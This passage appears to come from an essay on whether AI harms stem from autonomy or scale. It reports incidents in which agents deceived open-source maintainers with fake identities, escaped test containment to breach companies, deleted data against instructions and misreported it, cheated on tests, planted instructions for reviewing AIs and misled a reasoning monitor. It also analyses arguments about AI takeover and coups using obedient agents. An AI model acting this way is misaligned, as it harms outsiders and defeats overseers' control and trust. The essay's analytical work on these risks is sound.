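Collusion between language models may also be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments used identical or nearly identical agents, and finds that collusion weakens when the agents differ, for example in patience. In the pricing example, if one firm values future profit at only δ = 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 20 to it. If a price war makes the next round worth a fifth less, or 16, cutting the price is worth 18 + 0.5 × 16 = 26, so the firm cuts its price and the collusion breaks down. Real companies differ in many ways, so the experiments with identical agents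 probably overstate the danger, unless many companies buy the same agent.

### Traders that share a model

Traders that share a model can also cause a crash. A market can set sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, because some pay too much and others too little. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that this works only if their errors are independent. Traders that use the same model may all be wrong in the same direction, a correlated failure.

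*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a striking measurement from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. A thousand forecasters with that correlation would still be worth less than 1.5, so adding more of them would hardly improve the market's judgement.

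Correlation also makes extreme events more likely. Suppose 1,000 agents hold 100 contracts each, and each agent has a one-in-fifty chance of selling everything in any given minute. If they decide independently, about 20 of them sell in a typical minute, for a total of about 2,000 contracts. If they all make the same decision, they sell nothing in most minutes but sell 100,000 contracts in one minute out of fifty. Average sales are the same in both cases, but the second produces a one-minute sale larger than the entire sale in May 2010.

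*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* combined decisions by real language models with a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for their correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also cites an experiment in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. More capable models acted more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

Simple programs can fail together too. Many of the absurdly priced trades in May 2010 came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Each order was harmless on its own, but falling prices triggered many of them at once. Correlated failure therefore requires many similar programs, but those programs don't have to choose how to pursue their goals. Language models extend the problem to decisions that firms used to leave to people, who would have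 disagreed with one another.

How serious this is in real markets remains uncertain. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, describes it as plausible that agents with similar training will rush to sell at the same time. It also reports a lack of studies on how large numbers of these agents affect a market.

### Halts, price bands and order checks

The first remedy was already in place in May 2010. The exchange where E-minis trade had a mechanism that paused trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then restarted with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

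The five-second pause is close to an experiment on speed, because it stopped trading without changing how any program made decisions. The price stabilised immediately afterwards, even though large investors were still selling heavily. Buyers had been willing to trade but had not arrived fast enough. However, this was only one event, and the price might have been about to recover anyway. Some traders may also have used the pause to reconsider, in which case it added a little judgement as well as time.

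Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial in which exchanges halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% or more within five minutes. Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chair, told the Senate that the aim was to limit how far a share price could move before a pause. Exchanges later replaced these halts with price bands. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* explains that a stock that moves a set percentage within a rolling five-minute period enters a "limit state", which restricts trading in it.

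Sudden price swings still happened in other markets. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kirilenko and his co-authors mention a "flash rally" in US government bonds in October 2014.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed limits the brokers set in advance. The rule already applied to Knight when it lost $460 million, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the company met it. The SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million. Knight's failure is a reason to doubt companies' own assurances that they comply, but it is weak evidence against the rule, since the required controls could have stopped the faulty orders.

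These remedies limit how fast prices can move or how much a broker can order. None requires a person to approve each trade or restricts how a program chooses its strategy. That is some evidence that speed and volume caused the accidents, though regulators may also have preferred rules that were easy to enforce.

The same measures do not stop collusion, because two programs that keep a price 10% too high for a year never trigger a halt. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, which these programs do not make. New systems may also lack the existing protections against accidents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* assessed academic designs for trading agents and found that none included the controls that market rules require.

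### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An exchange can halt trading because every order for its contracts passes through its computers. It can also see trouble immediately in prices and reverse some of the damage later. American exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the 2010 crash.

Most activity outside exchanges can't be paused for five seconds, because agents that write to fraud victims or break into online shops act through thousands of unrelated businesses. The nearest equivalent is for the company that provides the model to suspend an account if it notices the abuse, but it can't stop a model that criminals have downloaded to their own computers. The damage is also harder to see, since victims may not report a fraud for weeks, and some of it can't be undone, such as the theft of a customer's data.

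## Harmful actions nobody asked for

The strongest evidence for the autonomy explanation comes from single agents that did harm their users had not requested. Attacks ordered by criminals are poor evidence about agents that go wrong by themselves, because the criminals want the harm. Most known cases of unrequested harm happened in 2026, during tests of how well AI models can hack. In these tests, an agent has to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and is not meant to touch anything outside it.

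### An attack on an open-source project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

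In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then wrongly treated a public software project as part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it under a false identity. When an outside developer warned the maintainers that the code was dangerous, Mythos 5 created another fake person to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an "honest mistake" while trying to put the malicious code back in. It was still pressing the maintainers when its computing budget ran out.

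A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI had set Mythos 5 the task of finding the hidden data, but the model was running unsupervised and chose how to do it. AISI had neither told it to deceive anyone nor told it not to.

The test's design was partly to blame. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended method, which made an honest solution nearly impossible. But AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

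### Replays in which the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainers were simulated "personas". If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the attack in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, October 2026).

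Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 statements. These suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns.

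With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 replays. The researchers also questioned it directly at the same point. After about four statements, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it mostly stopped, but still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's own replays of the attack. When the replays started from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. When they started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

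The two sets of replays are consistent if Mythos 5 considers possible harm when choosing a plan but hardly reconsiders once the plan is under way. In that case, a person who reviews the plan at the start may prevent more harm than one who reviews a step much later. People also seem to be better at reviewing plans, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they refuse permission for single actions.

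Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason the model gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
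| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier.

This experiment is close to one column of the grid. Every model had the same access, the same exercises and the same lack of supervision, so the difference between 60% and 0% came from the models. The models also varied in capability, but that can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1.

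### Break-ins at real companies

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had gone to the police but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

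According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal hacking test. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) says they were looking for information that would help them do well on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. They moved through Hugging Face's internal infrastructure over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events.

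These models, too, ran unsupervised and chose their own methods. Whether they also chose their own goal depends on how one describes OpenAI's goal. If OpenAI wanted a high score, the models pursued that goal in an unwelcome way, by stealing the answers. If it wanted an honest measurement of their skill, they pursued a slightly different goal. Either way, their behavior can be explained without a goal unrelated to the test.

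Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Two of the incidents had clear consequences for outsiders:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
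- Opus 4.7 confused a fictional target with a real company of a similar name. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

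### A deleted database

Agents also do unrequested damage in ordinary work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

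The agent had been given a task and chose a disastrous way to do it, and nobody checked the command before it ran. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. That limit on access would have saved Lemkin's data however badly the agent chose.

Developers now test for this kind of accident. In one test, Opus 4.5 took destructive actions in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises one of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour it saw in early versions of Mythos Preview came from attempts to finish users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

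### One copy is enough

The earlier test can be reversed by holding scale fixed and supposing that each of these agents was a single copy, as slow and expensive as a human worker. Lemkin would still have lost his database, because one command deleted it, and Opus 4.7 would still have deleted the company's records. The attack on the open-source project used some code, a few messages and two or three invented people, all of which a person could have produced in a day or two. Anthropic's incidents didn't depend on speed either, since each run was one copy working for 10 to 34 hours.

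The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear case, because speed probably made it worse even though it didn't cause the decision to break in. If the 17,000 events took place over 48 hours, there was one about every ten seconds. A person who needed a minute for each would have taken 283 hours, or seven working weeks, and the company would have had much longer to notice.

In the second thought experiment, a person makes every decision in advance, and nearly all of the harm disappears. No one at AISI would have chosen to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, and Lemkin had already said no.

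Scale can still affect whether such an incident happens. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A company that ran only 100 such tests would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing an incident. Each incident needed only one agent, but Anthropic ran so many tests that a rare incident became likely. In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, even five runs would have had about a 69% chance of producing at least one.

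### Are these just software errors?

A supporter of the scale explanation can reply that unreliable software has always done things nobody asked for. Knight Capital's program bought billions of dollars of shares the company didn't want, and engineers call that a bug. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets after AISI had given them internet access and switched off their safeguards. Anthropic at first described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

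Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which would make internet access a necessary cause. The Opus 4.7 case looks much like an ordinary mistake, because when Anthropic replayed it with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often.

This reply is much weaker for Mythos 5. Knight's program repeated one wrong step until somebody stopped it, whereas Mythos 5 tried a new tactic at each obstacle and used a fake reviewer when a real one objected. Its mistakes were also consistently biased. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a project file of instructions for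 an AI programming assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Random errors would sometimes have led it to think that a simulated person was real.

Anthropic has since withdrawn its first interpretation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed them to continue. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

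Even if this is an error, that does little to support the scale explanation. If an agent misjudges what it is allowed to do, developers need to change what it decides or have something else check its decisions. Limiting the number of copies wouldn't correct the misjudgment.

### How scale multiplies the harm

Such a limit would reduce the number of incidents, though, because

> expected events = number of runs × rate per run

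The security startup Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. The table uses the tracker's December 2026 rates to estimate the number of cheating cases for two different numbers of runs.

| Model | Cheating rate | Expected events in 100 runs | Expected events in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | About 1 | 8,000 |
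| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About 4 | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8 | 80,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | About 51 | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | About 63 | 628,000 |

A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra a million times should expect it to cheat in 8,000 of those runs, though someone who tries it a hundred times may never see it cheat and could reasonably call it trustworthy. If use grows tenfold, the developer has to cut the cheating rate to a tenth to keep the number of cases the same.

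The 8,000 is the number of runs multiplied by the rate of cheating, so we can't attribute one share of it to the runs and another to the rate. But we can compare changes that somebody could make. Switching from the worst model in the table to the best reduces cheating as much as cutting the number of runs by a factor of nearly 80, and few businesses would accept so large a cut in runs.

Cheating also isn't necessarily harmful. In its own tests, UK AISI counts any step outside the permitted scope and any action the rules forbid as cheating, and many of these affect nobody outside the test. If one case in a thousand hurt somebody, eight of the 8,000 cases would be harmful.

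### Why test rates may not carry over

A single model's rate can vary widely between settings. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's original test. It attacked outsiders in 60% of the simulated exercises, and took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs when Anthropic recreated a hacking test with no permitted solution. Anthropic's first search, which covered many models and tests, found an incident in about 0.004% of runs.

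Harmful actions are probably less common in ordinary use than in tests. Testers choose difficult or tempting tasks and often remove safeguards, and a hacking test tells the agent to attack something. Anthropic considers behaviour like that in its four incidents unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Some models may also misbehave because they detect that a test isn't real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its simulated runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would do the same to a real person.

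But test rates can also be too low. AISI describes its cheating figures as lower bounds because the automatic monitor that reads the records may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its counts reflect what its current tools detect and aren't absolute claims about any model.

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test in only 2% of the simulated exercises, while the later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, said so far more often. XenoSpectrum points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about what this means. Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Until somebody can separate these two explanations, the newest models' low attack rates are weak evidence of how they will act at work.

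Even a much lower rate would matter at large scale. Suppose the true rate in ordinary use is a thousand times lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, at 0.0008%, or eight cases per million runs. The low estimate is that the world's hardware could soon run 33 million agents at once. If each did one task a day, they would produce about 264 cases a day.

Harmful runs are also hard to find among so many harmless ones. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, too many for any team of people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The wider search found no other incidents as severe as the four.

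### Copies that fail together

Correlation between failures doesn't change their average rate but makes them happen together, as with traders that share a model. If a million people each do their household accounts every evening, and each makes a serious error on one evening in 125, the same 0.8% rate, then on almost any evening between 7,700 and 8,300 of them will make one. The errors will all be different, and a bank can employ enough staff to sort them out.

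Now suppose that a million copies of one agent do the accounts instead, and that they fail only when the bank redesigns its website, which happens once every 125 evenings. A million households then need help on the same evening. The bank's staff may well be using the same agent.

There is some evidence that copies of a model make the same choices. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company in four separate runs, and it chose the same company each time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs from AISI's test. In six of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the same computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

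These runs also shared a task, and people given the same misleading instructions would make similar mistakes. But a group of people would probably include somebody who asked a question, refused or told a manager. In AISI's replays with all 16 statements, none of the 25 copies of Mythos 5 gave up the attack.

Copies of an agent can also make one another's behavior worse. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Anthropic saw nothing like this in its four incidents, where each copy worked alone.

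A flaw shared by every copy of a model is easier to repair than the separate faults of a million careless people, because the developer can correct all the copies at once. But somebody has to discover the flaw first, and an automatic check may share it. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour by reading an agent's reasoning. It would have missed the malicious Python package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. Running more copies of that monitor would not have helped. A different kind of check, the filter against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public model Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth.

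## Which arguments for catastrophe survive when autonomy is held fixed

The models in Anthropic's hacking incidents showed no sign of having their own goals, but the best-known argument for an AI catastrophe is about systems that have them. Catastrophe here means harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction or people permanently losing control over their future.

No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no cases to compare. But we can still hold autonomy fixed in an argument by listing its premises, removing the one that depends on autonomy, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Of six common arguments, only the one about takeover by AI systems fails when those systems pursue no goals except the ones people set. Most of the others still depend on systems that run unsupervised.

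### Takeover by AI with its own aims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the takeover argument in six premises. In shortened form, they say that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
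4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each of the six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so their product is the probability of the conclusion. Carlsmith estimated that probability at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022.

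The argument applies only to systems that plan using a model of the world broad enough to work out what would happen if they had more computing power, or if people tried to switch them off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board, so its plans can't involve gaining power over people. A system with a broader model has a reason to seek power because power helps with almost any objective.

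Premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument require AI systems to choose their own goals. Carlsmith attributes the power-seeking to "problems with their objectives", meaning that the systems pursue something their makers did not intend. If every system instead pursued only goals that people set, by means those people would accept, the first two premises would still hold, but the rest would no longer follow. Such systems could still do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith points out that they could do only as much as their existing power allowed, and that they would not resist when people tried to stop them.

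A critic could reply that an agent may seek power as a means to a goal that somebody set. An agent cannot finish a task after its owner switches it off, so it may try to prevent that. Mythos 5 invented fake people to complete an exercise that AISI had given it. So part of the takeover argument survives if people set the goal but don't limit the means, and how much survives depends on the goal. Controlling a country would do little to help an agent finish tonight's accounts, but it might greatly help one told to maximise a company's profits for ever. Carlini makes the related point that a system could destroy humanity out of indifference to human life, without any desire to do harm.

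### How far takeover relies on numbers

Premise 5 needs an account of how AI systems could overpower everyone. An older answer is that a single system might become intelligent enough to out-plan, out-hack and manipulate all of humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that systems no cleverer than people would be enough if there were many of them. He leaves aside why they would attack, and assumes for the sake of argument that they want to and that they coordinate.

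His estimate rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used in training could then run copies for a total of

> 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one and the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

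The inputs are rough estimates for a system built around 2036. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, the total would fall to 30 million, still about ten times the size of the American armed forces. Epoch AI has more recently projected that the world's hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, which makes numbers of this size look realistic, although today's agents cannot do everything a person can.

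In Karnofsky's version of the argument, takeover needs both autonomy and scale, like the harms in the grid that appear only when both are high. One human-level copy with a goal of its own, working at human speed, could not take over the world, because it would be about as dangerous as one skilled criminal. Hundreds of millions of copies that pursue only the goals people set would be an enormous workforce, but they could not take over either.

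A limit on copies might not prevent catastrophe, because an agent with its own aims could get around it. Karnofsky considers a world where people run very few human-level systems. One of them could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit human helpers and earn money to rent more computing power. The scale would then result from the agent's choices, so this version of the argument supports the autonomy explanation.

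Karnofsky also answers two common objections. The first is that people could unplug the servers. He replies that the systems could persuade or pay human allies to rent property for them, or make it look as if they were still doing their normal work. The second is that the AI systems of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. He replies that if the systems coordinate, only the total strength of AI against humans matters. This reply is weaker because it depends on coordination, which is the point in dispute. He says little about how the systems would coordinate, except that they could email one another. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but it is much less clear why systems from rival companies would take the same side. The number of copies of a single model may therefore matter more than the total number of agents.

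### Seizure of power with obedient agents

A small group of people could use the same numbers without any AI system having aims of its own:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, including soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, talk to the press or change sides, and this limits what a ruler can do.
3. Sufficiently capable agents could do their work.
4. Agents that obey the ruler will not refuse.
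5. A few people with enough obedient agents could therefore seize power, or keep it, against almost everyone's wishes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the first two premises matter. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces. If the state badly harms the part of the population those people come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Carlini writes that a dictator often has to keep 10% to 20% of the population content, and that AI could reduce that share to a tiny fraction, though he adds that politics is well outside his field.

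A plot is much more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 helpers (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 90% with ten. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully and influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing most of the helpers with agents would still remove most of the risk of exposure.

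This argument doesn't require agents to choose their own ends, but it does require them to be autonomous in the other two senses, because an agent that does an official's job has to make the official's everyday decisions, most of them alone. Suppose a government replaces a million staff with agents. If each agent needs an hour of supervision per eight-hour shift, the government still needs 125,000 loyal supervisors. If each agent needs only a minute, the government needs about 2,100.

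Training agents to do exactly what their operator orders weakens the argument for expecting an AI takeover but strengthens the argument for expecting a human one. Some models refused to run Squire's furniture scam. Agents that likewise refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human staff provide, but whoever controls the training can choose not to teach agents to refuse.

This verdict faces two good objections. Human refusal is already an unreliable protection, because soldiers and officials have often obeyed terrible orders. A legitimate government, the courts and the rest of the army might also have agents. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that the plotters' agents are much better than everyone else's or have access to weapons and communications that the others lack.

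This argument may also be hard to separate from AI takeover. A ruler who replaces the army with agents no longer has soldiers to use against them. If the agents turned out to have aims of their own, the coup would have given them control of the state. Still, the argument works even if every agent is perfectly loyal, so it doesn't depend on agents choosing their own ends.

### Mass surveillance and total enforcement

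Carlini worries that governments will soon be able to watch everyone:

1. Cameras, phones and computers can already record most of what people do.
2. Governments have made little use of most of these records, because people had to interpret them and people are expensive.
3. Models can interpret them very cheaply.
4. A government could therefore watch everybody and enforce every law.
5. With that power, it could suppress almost any opposition.

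In 1900, he writes, a government needed a large team to follow a dissident on foot. By the 1950s one person could listen to many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. Total enforcement would extend this surveillance to offences that the police now ignore, such as driving slightly too fast or leaving a coffee cup in a park.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what each way of tracking a person would cost over 28 days, with an FBI agent's time valued at $50 an hour. That is how long police followed a suspect's car in *United States v. Jones*, using a GPS tracker they had attached to it.

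| Method | Agents needed throughout | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | 5 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Covert pursuit on foot | 5 | $168,000 | $250 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | 2 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | None | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | None | $30 | $0.04 |

The police could follow 770 people with GPS trackers for the price of following one person with a team in cars. Most of the saving came from needing less human labor. Using a beeper took two agents instead of five and cut the cost by a little over half. A GPS tracker took four hours of agents' time to install and remove, and the beeper cost almost 300 times as much.

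These figures leave out the cost of equipment and of analyzing the results. If an analyst spent an hour a day reading one suspect's movements, 28 days of analysis would cost $1,400, nearly six times as much as the tracking. AI can now remove much of the cost of analysis.

The surveillance argument requires very little autonomy. A GPS tracker runs unsupervised but makes no choices. A model that looks for suspicious behaviour makes judgements, but it can do so without taking any action, as did the model that found an affair in the Enron emails.

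Surveillance on this scale already exists. According to The Flaw, the company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month, compares them with a national database and alerts police officers within seconds. Checking that many by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 174,000 full-time staff. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes police centres across the United States that combine feeds from cameras, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) reports that officers have used the technology to stalk former partners, and that police in Arkansas held a couple with a small baby at gunpoint after a reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Carlini doubts that a determined government would care about such errors. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 5,000 would flag 20,000 people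 in a country of 100 million.

The argument about surveillance is weakest at the step from watching to enforcing. A computer can send a speeding fine by post, but somebody still has to arrest a protester, and that person may refuse. To cause a catastrophe, a government would need loyal police or obedient machines as well as surveillance, as in the argument about seizing power.

Some people also dispute that universal surveillance would be bad. Lehman, a writer, argues that cameras everywhere would deter crime and so bring fewer people into the justice system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, replies that the same cameras would let officials record every parcel on his porch and when his children leave for school. They disagree about the value of privacy, which does not change how much autonomy the surveillance argument needs.

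Legal scholars have proposed remedies that respond to scale. Bankston and Soltani suggest that a new surveillance technique breaches a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. This rule would allow the beeper but not the GPS tracker. They welcome more efficient policing but argue that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, a volume limit like the one on refund claims but applied to the state.

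### Gradual loss of human influence

The main argument of Kulveit and colleagues involves neither a coup nor a hostile AI system:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
2. AI will replace much of that work, because it will be cheaper and better.
3. People will then find it harder to influence these systems in either way.
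4. Where the systems reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Losses in one system will spread to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, so companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and citizens take less part in politics. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might similarly have less reason to listen to voters.

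This argument doesn't require any agent to pursue a goal that nobody set. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event. But the argument does require agents to choose their own means and work with little supervision. If people had to review every decision carefully, the economy would still need people, and premise 3 would be much weaker.

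Competition makes such careful review unlikely to last. In the earlier supervision example, a company that spent an hour checking each attempt would pay eleven times as much as a rival that spent a minute. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind for this reason. The argument also depends on scale, since a few agents could not replace a country's workforce.

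One objection is that if every agent serves an owner, the owners still have influence, so the result would be extreme inequality rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up building vast computing centres for purposes that mean nothing to people, but somebody or something would have to pay for them. They suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but those systems would then be choosing their own ends. They also suggest that states may come to serve their own survival, which could happen without AI systems choosing their ends. An organisation can pursue growth that none of its managers particularly want if those who resist lose their jobs to those who don't. The argument is therefore convincing about most people's loss of influence, but less so about the owners'.

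Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In the scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, resist and change their governments' policies. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and Jedlička thinks expecting very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before it arrives.

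Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate resistance. They expect companies to spend some of their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and they expect automated police to make protest less effective. They call the outcome a substantial risk, not a certainty, so the likelihood of resistance does not refute them. But people would have to resist before AI had replaced most workers, because a strike works only while employers need them. Conflict may also make things worse, since a government that fears a rebellion or a rival state has more reason to automate its army.

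### Failures among many interacting agents

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them would do so alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, provide most of this argument:

1. Agents with different owners will increasingly deal with one another, including in finance, energy and war.
2. Even if each agent does what its owner wants, together they can produce a result that nobody wants.
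3. Cheap copying, speed and shared models make such failures larger and faster.
4. A large enough failure in a vital system would be a catastrophe.

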